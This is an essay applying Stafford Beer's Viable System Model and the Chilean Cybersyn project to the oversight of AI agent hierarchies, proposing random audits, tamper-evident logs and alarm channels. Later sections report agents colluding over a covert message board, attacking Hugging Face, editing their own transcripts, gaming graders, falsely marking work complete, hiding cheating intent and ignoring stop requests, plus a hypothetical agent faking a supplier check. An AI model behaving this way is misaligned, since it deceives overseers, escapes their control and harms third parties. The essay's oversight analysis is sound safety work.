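The two accounts agree that the room wasn't ready and that nobody had designed the network for this purpose. They differ over whether sorting the messages counts as using the model. Beer called the urgent messages algedonic, and they did bypass the ordinary bureaucracy to reach people who could act on them. But fire brigade switchboards also give priority to urgent calls, and they don't need Beer's model to do so.

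*Networked Information and Industrial Output* tries to measure the telex's effect on production during the strike, which cut industrial output by roughly 9%. It uses monthly data for twenty sectors and a model that predicts how much the loss of trucking would hurt each one. Four sectors the government had prioritized exceeded the model's predictions by an average of 17 points on the output index. However, about one in ten random selections of four sectors shows as large an advantage over the rest. The benefit was also concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so it is hard to tell how much of it was due to the telex.

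The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, so better logistics may have given the government more time without defeating the strikers. When the lorry owners struck again in August 1973, the team set up two special operations rooms. According to Espejo's figures, quoted by Beer, only 10 to 30% of the usual lorries were running, but supplies of fuel and essential food stayed at their earlier levels, which Beer says were already low.

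### Who checked the figures?

Each plant supplied its own figures. A typist sent them by telex, staff at the receiving station checked the format, and Cyberstride tested whether they were plausible. A false figure that looked normal would have passed, like many of the auditors' readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat.

A sporadic audit could have caught such a figure, but Beer's account of the project describes no programme of surprise visits to plants. The engineers who drew the flow charts saw the operations in detail, but they came by agreement to set up the indicators, and their task did not include checking the figures later. Beer had told them to enlist the workers' help, and he was uneasy to find that some of them didn't do this in the spirit he intended.

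On a chart from late 1972, Beer assigned the direct line that became the sporadic audit to DIRINCO, a government agency for fair trading and price control. He thought it had all the marks of a regulator for this role, and explained that his team had not worked with it because they had merged two recursion levels into one. But an agency that enforces price rules is arguably closer to command than to audit, and it would have had little reason to check whether a cement plant's output figures were true.

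Cybersyn therefore tested the alarm only partially, mostly at its lower levels, and hardly tested the audit. In a paper of April 1973, Beer judged the project differently depending on its aim. He thought that the technical work had succeeded and that managers might still use it, but that the benefit to ordinary people was uncertain. If the aim was a new system of government, he thought the project had failed.

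### Evidence for the model as a whole

The coup would have ended Cybersyn however good the design was, so better evidence has to come from other applications. In his 1989 paper, Beer listed applications in a bakery, steelmakers, banks, ports, health services and national governments, but said that no systematic archive existed. Without one, nobody can work out a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts are missing from the list. Consultants also have more reason to write up projects that went well.

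Parts of Cybersyn were later reused outside Chile. Espejo and his students in Britain rewrote Cyberstride for microcomputers under the name Cyberfilter, and tried to sell it to companies such as Hoechst and 3M. The clients were more interested in having someone model their organization than in the software. In Uruguay, a team working for the president's office adopted the Harrison–Stevens forecasting method to follow the government's performance. Espejo was impressed with the results but found little sign of the Viable System Model in them. The method evidently works without the rest of Beer's design, so its successes are weak evidence for the model.

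The most direct test of the whole model is a survey reported in *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016). They turned the model's functions into questions about real organizations and tested statistically whether organizations with better-developed functions were also more viable. The data supported the model. This is stronger evidence than a collection of success stories, because the survey could have found no relationship.

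But a survey of this kind can't show what caused what. A prosperous firm can afford a planning department, so its intelligence function may be a result of its success. If the same manager describes both the structure and the results, a manager who is happy with the firm may rate both highly. The survey also leaves out firms that have already collapsed, although a theory of viability should explain how they differed from the survivors. Nor can it easily distinguish Beer's theory from the simpler idea that well-run firms tend to do well at everything.

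Most other studies are single cases. Hildbrand and Bodhanya (2014), for example, applied the model to a sugarcane supply chain. Such a study may be useful to the people involved, but without a comparison group it doesn't show whether another framework, or a few days of careful thought, would have helped as much.

No study seems to have tested the sporadic audit or the alarm channel separately from the rest of the model. A company with forty similar branches could test the audit by starting unannounced visits at twenty of them, chosen at random, and seeing whether hidden problems came to light sooner there. It could test an alarm line in the same way. For now, the best evidence on each channel comes from people who weren't testing Beer's model, such as Olken, who studied village roads, and the researchers who counted hospital alarms.

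### Does the model fit everything?

Critics have objected that the model fits any organization and therefore predicts little. Some of Beer's own statements support this objection. In *Brain of the Firm* he contends that all viable organizations "are really like this already". He also allows that some features may be only rudimentary or vestigial, and that the people performing a function may belong to a department with another name. With those allowances, an analyst can find five systems in almost any organization. If a small firm has nobody studying the future, for example, the analyst can count the owner's reading of the trade press as intelligence.

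Beer replied that the model was falsifiable, which is the philosopher Karl Popper's test for a scientific theory, and that nobody had falsified it. The model does appear falsifiable, since a single organization that stayed viable for decades without one of the five functions would refute it.

It is hard to get everyone to agree that a case counts against the model. If a firm survives with no sign of coordination, a defender can look harder and discover that the foremen settle their clashes over lunch. If a firm collapses with all five functions in place, a defender can say that one of them wasn't working properly, or that the cause was external. Beer made the latter argument about Chile, comparing the complaint that Cybersyn hadn't withstood foreign pressure to complaining that a man "cannot adapt to a bullet through the heart". That is a reasonable response to a coup, but it means that the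 government's fall couldn't count against the model, even though its survival the previous October had counted in favour.

The objection is weaker if the model is only a checklist, because a checklist can be useful without predicting anything. Beer did call the model a diagnostic tool. But he also claimed to have found what every viable system needs, and a manager who spends money to add a missing function is relying on that stronger claim.

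Researchers could test the model by settling its definitions in advance. For example, analysts could score 200 firms on each function without knowing how the firms were doing, using a written rule for what is too rudimentary to count. Five years later, the researchers would check which firms had failed. The two channels should be easier to test than the whole model, because it is fairly clear whether a firm makes unannounced inspections or has a line that bypasses its managers. If firms with unannounced inspections later suffered as many large, long-hidden losses as similar firms without them, that would be evidence against Beer's claim for the audit.

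## How would the design apply to a hierarchy of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can make a payment or change a database as well as write text. Each use of a tool is a tool call. In an agent hierarchy, an agent called an orchestrator splits a goal into tasks and assigns them to other agents, which may split them further. Beer's nested systems always had people at the bottom, but an agent hierarchy has people only at the top, and most of what they know about the work below comes from summaries that the orchestrators write.

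Suppose a wholesaler has one team of agents to pay suppliers, one to order stock and one to answer customers. Each team has an orchestrator and fifty worker agents. Three people in an operations office are responsible for all three teams, and the directors decide what the agents are for.

### The parts of the hierarchy

| Part of the model | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Operating units (System One) | The payments, stock and customer teams |
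| Coordination (System Two) | Shared records and queues, and locks that stop two agents from changing the same record at once |
| Operational management (System Three) | The operations office, with software that enforces budgets and permissions |
| Intelligence (System Four) | People and agents who study new models, new kinds of fraud and changes in the market |
| Policy (System Five) | The directors |

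The orchestrators are the hardest part to place. Although they hand out work, it makes more sense to treat each one as the manager of an operating unit than as operational management. Otherwise an auditor would report to an orchestrator, whose own summaries need checking. With orchestrators as unit managers, the operations office can bypass them and go directly to the workers, as the engineer in the steelworks bypassed the annealing manager. A standing team with a complete job is a reasonable candidate for a viable system, unlike a worker agent that exists for ten minutes to pay one invoice.

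Agents need coordination for the same reason steel departments do. Suppose the warehouse is 100 crates short, and a stock agent and a customer agent both see this and order 100. The next day both see a surplus of 100 and cancel 100, so the shortage returns. Each agent responds correctly to the figure it sees, but together they keep the stock swinging between shortage and surplus. A shared list of pending orders would solve the problem without anyone having to tell the agents what to do.

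In the resource bargain, each team gets a budget and tools, and has to account for how it uses them. Some rules are not negotiable, for example that no agent may pay into a new bank account until someone has confirmed it with the supplier. The wholesaler can write this rule into the agents' instructions, or build it into a gateway, the software through which every payment must pass. Enderle, in *Your Multi-Agent Framework Handles Operations. What About the Other Five?*, warns that an agent works from a limited stretch of recent text, and that an instruction may drop out of it after 20 to 40 exchanges. He would make agents acknowledge each directive, carry it out and report back with evidence, all by set deadlines. That seems sensible for ordinary tasks, but a gateway is safer for payments because it still enforces the rule when the agent has lost the instruction.

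Policy must be spelled out in more detail for agents than for people. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that employees learn much of what a manager cares about through training and conversation, but agents can't be relied on to do so. They propose that, before the agent starts work, the person in charge write down rules, values and conditions for calling a human, then inspect what happened and revise them. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and reviewing only overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work.

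This is close to Beer's idea of autonomy under policy, although Baum and colleagues draw on other traditions. It depends heavily on the inspections, because nobody can write a rule for a problem they haven't thought of.

### An audit of tool calls

A sporadic audit of the payments team would start from the tool calls and their effects in the world rather than the orchestrator's summary. Someone outside the hierarchy would choose the work to examine at random. The auditor, who may be a person or an independent AI system, would compare the original records with the bank statement, the telephone company's log and the supplier's account of what happened. These outside sources matter because a note saying that an agent confirmed some bank details is only the agent's own report.

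The agents' software has to keep records that make this possible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions for an audit to reach a defensible verdict:

- The record must show the action in enough detail to reconstruct it. "Payment made" is little use without the amount and the account.
- It must include the context. A payment looks clean if the log leaves out two earlier attempts that the gateway blocked.
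- It must contain the facts that decide whether the agent followed the rule. If the log has no field for the confirmation call, a million other entries won't show whether anyone made it.
- It must trace responsibility back up the chain. If the log names only the worker that paid, the auditor can't tell which orchestrator set the task.
- The auditor must be able to trust it.

For this last condition, Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, a code links each entry to the one before, so a later change breaks the chain. Digital signatures also let an outsider check the record without trusting the company's own system. The wholesaler would need at least an append-only log on a system that its agents have no permission to administer. The extra computing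 time seems small. In a test that Nian and colleagues report, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

Even a complete list of actions leaves some questions open, such as whether a human was able to intervene (Janssen, 2026, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*). A log might show that an agent asked for approval of a payment at 3:00 a.m. and made it two seconds later when nobody objected. To establish whether anyone could have intervened, the log would also have to show who had the authority to stop the payment at that moment and how long they had to do it. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts reach better findings from richer records, but hasn't reported any results.

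The auditor also needs access to the agents' instructions and the outside systems without having to ask an orchestrator. Like the engineer in the steelworks, she shouldn't give orders, so read-only access is mostly enough. But she also needs to be able to stop anyone from deleting the records, and to raise an alarm if she finds harm in progress.

### An alarm that no agent can close

The alarm channel would lead to a named person with the authority to halt the agents. An agent, the gateway, an employee or an unpaid supplier could trigger it. The signal needs to include little more than its severity, the agent concerned and any pending action. Agents must not be able to change where the signal goes, raise the threshold that triggers it or mark it as resolved.

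When no alarms arrive, the person can't tell whether nothing is wrong or the channel is broken. The system could therefore send a test signal every hour, and her phone could sound if the test fails to arrive. If she doesn't answer a real alarm within ten minutes, it should go to a deputy, and the payment should stay on hold in the meantime. The record should show who answered each alarm, when, and what they did, so that an auditor can later check whether anybody is really answering.

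Halting agents may be harder than halting a crane. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective, and that a rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to. For example, switching off the payments orchestrator won't necessarily stop the workers it has already started. The wholesaler can restore yesterday's database, but that won't recover money it has already paid out.

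For this reason, the gateway should hold irreversible actions until a person has looked at them. The named person should also be able to withdraw permissions from one agent, one team or the whole hierarchy. If she can only shut down everything, a false alarm will halt business for a day, and she will wait too long before acting on a real one.

### One payment, with and without the channels

Suppose a worker agent in the payments team receives an email that appears to come from a packaging supplier and gives new bank details. The agent rings the supplier's number on file, as the rule requires, but nobody answers. The invoice is due that day, so the agent marks the details as verified and pays £40,000 to a thief.

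Without either channel, the worker reports that it has verified the details and paid the invoice. The orchestrator combines this with other reports into a summary of 212 invoices, all paid on time. The operations office tells the directors that the payments team is performing well. Only the worker's report is false, and the orchestrator and the operations office each accurately summarize what they received. Six weeks later the real supplier asks for its money, but by then the thief has emptied the account.

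With an alarm channel, the gateway holds any payment above £10,000 to an account that changed in the past month, and alerts the named person. She checks the telephone log, finds one unanswered call and cancels the payment. An alarm that relied only on the agents would probably have missed this, because the worker had already recorded the details as verified.

If the invoice had been for £900, the gateway would have let the payment through. A sporadic audit probably wouldn't include that payment either, since the team makes thousands. But suppose the agents skip the confirmation for one in twenty changes of bank details. An auditor who checks 60 changes against the telephone log has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If she then looks for more, she may find that they cluster on days when invoices are due, and that the orchestrator's instructions heavily emphasize paying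 on time. The operations office can change those instructions, and can also make the gateway refuse payments to any new account, whatever the amount, until the telephone system itself shows an answered call.

### Earlier versions and current proposals

People have applied Beer's model to software for decades, as Espejo and his students did with Cyberfilter. Two later papers also refer to the model, though neither is about supervising a hierarchy of agents. *On the Design of a User-in-the-Loop Channel. With Application to Emergency Egress* (2015) describes how to build up an algedonic signal in stages from many sensors in a building, and likens this method to the Viable System Model. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), whose title refers to a factory-building game, uses the model to explain why a system needs to balance efficiency against adaptability.

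Kellogg (2026), in *Viable Systems*, applies the model to the inside of a single agent. He built two agents, Strix and Lumen, before he learned of the model, and then recognized its parts in them. For example, an agent's tool calls are its operations, and its stored values are its policy. As an algedonic signal, Strix records its "wins" in a file, and the last seven days of wins become part of its memory. Kellogg says he has had difficulty developing these signals.

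He wants an agent that can run itself for days, and he lets his agents edit their own memory. That may suit his purpose, but in a system meant for human oversight it would let the agent being checked control both the policy and the reports of success. His practice of judging an agent's honesty by its logs, rather than by its stored values, is more useful here.

Enderle's program ViableOS comes closest to including both of Beer's channels. It generates instructions and settings for an organization of agents, including an auditor that can read the other agents' work but not change it. The auditor runs on a model from a different provider, which should make it less likely to repeat their mistakes. In Enderle's example, an auditor checks the last five changes to a program and finds that the tests didn't actually pass.

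The alarm is less convincing. Enderle says it goes straight to policy and the human, but his sample settings list a policy agent before the human, with fifteen minutes for each step. If the policy agent can mark an alarm as handled, the human may never hear of it. Enderle also had not yet built the part that would enforce these settings while agents are running, so ViableOS offers its author's design but no evidence that it works.

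Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, look for Beer's functions in the AI industry. They interpret incident reports, red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), security thresholds and emergency kill switches as attempts to create algedonic channels. This uses the term too loosely, because a red team looks for problems, which is closer to an audit, and a kill switch is a way to respond to an alarm. Fletcher and Khan are more convincing when they warn that organizations often have the data they need but filter out the danger signals or treat them as an administrative nuisance.

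### The CASE framework

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) is the most detailed of these proposals. It divides the governance of a company's agents into four layers and assigns a science to each. Control theory covers the single agent, the theory of complex adaptive systems covers groups of interacting agents, and cybernetics covers the people who supervise agents. The fourth layer covers the whole fleet and uses the engineering methods that keep large online services reliable.

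In the supervisory layer, software deals with routine trouble, an AI system investigates what remains, and people decide the hardest cases. A severe alert skips these steps and goes to an accountable human executive through Beer's direct line. Telukunta and colleagues also adopt his recursion, so each department supervises its own agents within limits that the company sets. They do not adopt the sporadic audit. Their long list of controls includes signed records and quarterly drills of the override switches, but no unannounced inspection that compares what the agents did with the summaries.

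Their main test for oversight is an inequality:

human variety × engineered gain ≥ agent variety

"Gain" stands for everything that lets a few people deal with many agents, such as automatic sorting of alerts, summaries and AI assistants. The inequality has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and Telukunta and colleagues would block any deployment that fails it.

The result depends on how many conditions the company distinguishes for each agent. If a supervisor with 100 responses oversees five agents, each in one of ten conditions, there are 100,000 combinations and the gain must be at least 1,000. If the company distinguishes only "working", "stuck" and "stopped", there are 243 combinations, and a gain of 2.43 is enough. A company could therefore pass the test by distinguishing fewer conditions, without changing the agents. Another complication, noted in *The Agent Use of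 Agent Beings* (2026), is that agents with overlapping abilities make a group more reliable without widening the range of what it can do. Telukunta and colleagues accept that such quantities are hard to estimate in practice.

Gain is also hard to measure. A summary that leaves out the unanswered phone call saves the supervisor as much time as a good summary does, and the company will count both as gain unless somebody checks what the summaries omit. A sporadic audit would do that, so it is strange that the framework lacks one.

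Telukunta and colleagues also state the requirement in terms of entropy, H, which measures uncertainty:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

Here A is the agents' behaviour, O is the oversight system, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows O. The right-hand side is the information O carries about A, which can never exceed H(O). The inequality is therefore true of every oversight system, even one that is switched off, for which both sides are zero, so it can't be used to tell good oversight from bad.

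Their point about growth is more persuasive. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and 100 agents form 4,950. Software that makes it easy to launch agents therefore gives supervisors far more to deal with. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to fund the extra oversight at the same time as the extra agents.

They support the framework with three studies of public evidence. In the first, they collected 62 failures of AI agents and classified each by layer. They had expected a substantial share to belong mainly to the layers for groups of agents or human supervision, but only nine did, while 52 belonged to the single-agent layer. They attribute this partly to their rule of assigning each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. They put more weight on the finding that 51 of the 62 failures involved more than one layer.

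Language models did this classification, and the first author settled the disagreements. When a model from a second company repeated the work, the list grew from 50 failures to 62, mostly because the models differed on what counts as an agent. Their lists of additional layers overlapped by only about 17% on average. The finding about multiple layers depends on those lists, so it is less reliable than it appears.

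The second study examined the documentation of 22 products for running or monitoring agents. None fully covered how agents affect one another, and only three partially did. Eight fully supported human oversight, including all seven products for orchestrating agents.

In the third study, Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 deployments of agents from public descriptions. All fell into the lowest of five bands, largely because the scoring formula gives 60% of the weight to the weakest layer and 40% to the average of all four. None had published evidence of controls on how agents affect one another, so each scored zero on that layer. Most scored 0.25 on each of the other three, which made their average 0.1875 and their total 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075. The next band starts at 0.25, and a deployment with one zero would need to average about 0.83 on the other three layers to reach it.

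The study counted any control that a company hadn't made public as absent. Telukunta and colleagues doubt that secrecy explains the zeros, since they found hardly any products for that layer. But they also write that they have run a mechanism for every principle in the framework, at the scale of a very large company. If so, companies can have such controls without buying them from the vendors in the study or making them public.

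They also have a stake in the conclusions, because they recommend the kind of platform they have operated, and one of them works at the AI company AI71. To their credit, they published their data and code and reported two predictions that failed.

### Auditing a developer and auditing its agents

An audit of an AI developer may examine how the company trains, tests and protects its models, while an audit of operations examines what the wholesaler's agents did last Tuesday. Auditing the developer doesn't show what the agents do at work, just as inspecting a crane maker doesn't show how a steelworks uses its cranes. Some developers have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators should learn much more than occasional visitors would, but they can audit operations only if they can also read the records of agents at work. A developer that uses agents for its own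 research could let them examine both how it develops its models and what those agents do.

Neither audit can easily replace the other. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study that Microsoft helped fund, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know their models' weaknesses, which customers may not, but only customers know how they will use the models. If the wholesaler's auditor found that agents were skipping phone calls, the developer and its other customers would want to know. But Beer's channels run up and down one organization, and the developer is an outside supplier, so the wholesaler would need a separate arrangement to pass on what it found.

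Janssen argues from Ashby's law that a one-time audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because the audit happens once while the agents continually produce new behaviour. He describes this as an application of the law, not a proof. For example, the wholesaler might pass an audit in January, switch to a new model in February and give its agents a new payment tool in March. Repeated sporadic audits would partly meet the objection, although agents can do a great deal between audits.

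Some laboratories therefore monitor sequences of actions while agents are working. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential documents about a business deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. Company rules permit both actions, so checking each one separately isn't enough. The breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the traders, and a monitor can detect this only if the records link what the second agent sent to what the first one read. This monitoring is closer to Beer's alarm than to his audit, because it runs continuously and looks for patterns that somebody has already thought of.

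Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to understand a high-risk AI system, intervene in its operation and override it. Telukunta and colleagues say this duty applies from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the wholesaler's payments team would probably fall outside the category.

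Article 14 corresponds most closely to the power to halt. It does not require unannounced inspections or a channel that bypasses managers. Other articles require automatic logs, monitoring by the organizations that use a system, and further monitoring once it is on the market. By Janssen's argument, the logs alone may not prove that a person could have intervened. Baum and colleagues think that rules set in advance and conditions for calling a human are arguably in line with Article 14. If they are right, a company could comply without anyone watching its agents in real time. Whether a human hears of a problem would then depend on how well those conditions work.

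## Do audits and alarms work when the units are AI models?

Beer's audit and alarm channels rely on usually unstated assumptions about people, each of which can fail when the operating units are AI models. An engineer who audits a furnace assumes that the crew won't run it completely differently because he might visit, and that their log bears some relation to what they did. He also assumes that if one crew is cheating, the crew next door probably isn't cheating in the same way on the same day. A crane driver who pulls the alarm cord assumes that somebody will stop the crane.

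Some of the best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. In five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a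 platform where developers share AI models and data.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use didn't lead to the flag. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag without it. But they expected a grader to read their transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and to reject a flag obtained this way. So they tried to learn how the grader worked, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

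### Behaviour under inspection

An audit is most informative if the inspected unit behaves as it normally would, but AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of tests in which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness makes a model less likely to act covertly, so a good test result may partly reflect the awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

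How much this matters depends on how often the model recognizes tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never in a test it recognizes. If it recognizes 20% of tests, the measured rate of misbehavior will be 8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognizes 95%, the measured rate will be 0.5%. The 20.6% figure counts only cases in which the model mentioned the test, so the true recognition rate may be higher.

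This is a bigger problem for staged tests than for sporadic audits. When people do the work, an inspector usually has to turn up while it is going on, but a company can record everything its agents do and choose a week later which transcripts to read. The agent can't recognize such an audit while it is acting, because nobody has chosen its transcript yet.

However, an agent that expects everything to be inspected doesn't necessarily behave better. The ExploitGym agents expected a grader to read all their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record, and METR thinks this is an underestimate. Expecting an inspection gave them a reason to deceive the inspector, even though simply cheating would have been easier.

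Agents may also behave differently in different settings. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to the company's own preliminary experiments, described in its technical report on the incident, the instructions and software it uses for customers can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests by a factor of more than 100. If these results are right, the July transcripts would overstate the danger from agents that serve customers, but an audit of only those agents would have missed the attack. Auditors therefore need to sample every setting in which agents work, including research and training.

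### Records that agents write and change

Choosing transcripts afterwards works only if the transcripts are accurate. Much of the inaccuracy is fairly ordinary. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions in which coding agents worked from to-do lists. The agents marked 322 items as complete after editing files, and for 186 of them (57.8%) had run no check between the edit and the completion mark. The work may have been fine in many of those cases, but the mark was only the agent's claim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted finished work in every trial, but an external test accepted only 44% of it.

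A log can also mislead without anyone overclaiming. Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes (only about 1%) never succeeded. A log that recorded only the requests would still list those 40 changes as if they had been made.

The agents in the July incident also altered parts of their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot, although it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. But METR found the altered entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied for the investigation. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different log, in which case an auditor should ask for that one.

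Some information was missing for more ordinary reasons. The agents' working environments sometimes reset and lost recent activity, so METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. Records that would reveal tampering are still rare, and only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed kept them.

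The most useful record in July was the agents' reasoning. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and METR noticed that they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning even while they tried to disguise their actions. Auditors may not be able to count on this in future. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which means a monitor can infer less about the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

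Records from outside the hierarchy then become more important. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 events of the attack, although it didn't know which model was responsible. Comparing such records with the hierarchy's own is like the wholesaler's auditor checking an agent's note against the telephone company's log.

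### What a penalty could mean for a model

A steelworks can deter a department from skipping tests by taking money from its budget. What a company could take from a model is much less clear. It could shut down an agent or withdraw its permissions, but an agent that is about to finish its task may lose nothing. It could also lower the model's reward in training, which changes how later versions behave. That is closer to retraining the whole workforce than to fining one department, and it can work even if the model never anticipates the lower reward.

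The July agents did act as if they wanted to avoid a low score, but in a way that should worry anyone who wants to rely on deterrence. Agents that had already seen the calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the grader to fail them whatever they did next. Other agents recruited them for risky experiments, on the grounds that they had no score left to lose. Economists would call this a failure of marginal deterrence, in which the first offence already brings the maximum penalty, so no further penalty discourages a second.

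Training has sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly, and received a positive reward. Under the deterrence condition, cheating brought a gain and the penalty was negative. Beer's alarm for unusual success might have helped here, since a perfect copy is the sort of result that should prompt an audit.

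Penalizing a model in training for every audit finding may reduce the number of findings without reducing the number of faults. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to stop mentioning the intention, but it often went on cheating. It seems safer to use the findings to fix the tasks and permissions, and to keep some audit methods out of training so that developers can use them to check whether the fixes worked.

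Penalties are easier to apply to people than to AI models. If an audit finds that the payments agents have been inventing phone calls, the directors can bar the operations office from launching more agents until it fixes the problem. The office's managers have budgets and reputations to protect, so the deterrence condition applies to them as usual.

### Agents that say nothing

An alarm channel is of little use if agents never use it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested a very mild form of reporting. Agents logged in to a server to check its free disk space and were shown a notice. In one version, the notice was only a warning that asked the agent to acknowledge it and carry on. In 100 trials of this version with five models, no agent mentioned the warning to its operator. One model failed to register the notice in 12 of those trials, but in the other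 88 the agent saw it and did the job.

A stronger notice told agents to disconnect. In a first, smaller round of trials, the agents that withdrew also explained why. This suggests that agents may report a problem when it stops them from finishing a task and keep quiet when it doesn't. The wholesaler's thief got his money because the agent finished its task, so an alarm channel needs agents to report problems even when they can finish.

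Asking agents about their own conduct may work better. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after each answer, with a reward that depended only on the confession's honesty. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is encouraging for auditors, who can ask questions, but it is weaker evidence about alarms, which an agent has to raise without being asked.

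Agents can also report too readily. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model had broad access to a computer and instructions to act boldly. When it came across apparent fraud, it sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. An internal channel to a named person would make such a mistake much less harmful, because that person could check the evidence before anyone outside heard the accusation. Far less is known about how often agents wrongly accuse people or other agents than about how often they stay silent, and both rates probably depend heavily on the agents' instructions.

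In July, the main problem was that the agents stayed silent. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined it. Their reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". According to the version of the report on LessWrong, an online forum, one agent concluded that another agent's uploads were malicious and decided not to participate. Its refusal did nothing to protect Hugging Face, since hundreds of other agents took part. The warnings that OpenAI describes in its own report came from its staff, its monitoring software and a server that stopped working.

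### Seven hundred copies

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This undermines one argument for alarms, which is that in an organization of people, somebody will speak up if there are enough witnesses.

Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of alerting a human. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

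1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9%

Now suppose that the agents are identical, so that in 99 situations out of 100 no copy raises an alarm, and in the remaining one they all do. Each agent still has a 1% chance of raising the alarm, and the chance that at least one of them does is also only 1%. Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because they work on different tasks and their outputs are partly random.

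The message board made the agents even less independent. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. Using several different models would help somewhat, but METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. Some alarms should therefore come from sources other than language models, such as the wholesaler's payment gateway or an unpaid supplier.

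Similarity also helps auditors. In the earlier example, 1% of the agents had a persistent fault, so auditors had to examine 300 agents for a 95% chance of finding one that had it. If the fault is in the model, every copy has it. If it affects one action in ten, reading 29 actions from any of the copies gives a 95% chance of seeing it, however many copies there are. Correcting the model then fixes them all.

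But a clean result also means less. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations a sample of n similar ones is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0.5, then 300 clean agents are worth about two independent ones. Examining another 300 would add almost nothing.

Examining copies in different situations makes more sense. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An auditor who read only transcripts of successful work would therefore have seen little of the board. For the wholesaler, this means examining days when a supplier doesn't answer the phone and the invoice is due, because an agent that follows the rules when work is easy may break them under such conditions.

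### Asking an agent to stop

A person who receives an alarm needs to be able to stop the agent. Munirathinam tested whether agents stop when asked. In one experiment, an agent was partway through a routine health check of a server when it received a notice to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models, ignored the notice in all 40 trials and ran an average of about two and a half more commands, roughly the rest of the job.

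Whether these agents acknowledged the notice to stop depended on where it appeared. They never mentioned it when it came at the end of a command's output. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but kept working, usually finishing the task before noting that someone had asked them to stop. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, stopping in 16 of 20 trials with the notice in the output. In a later experiment with six models on a simulated task, agents stopped in only 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those.

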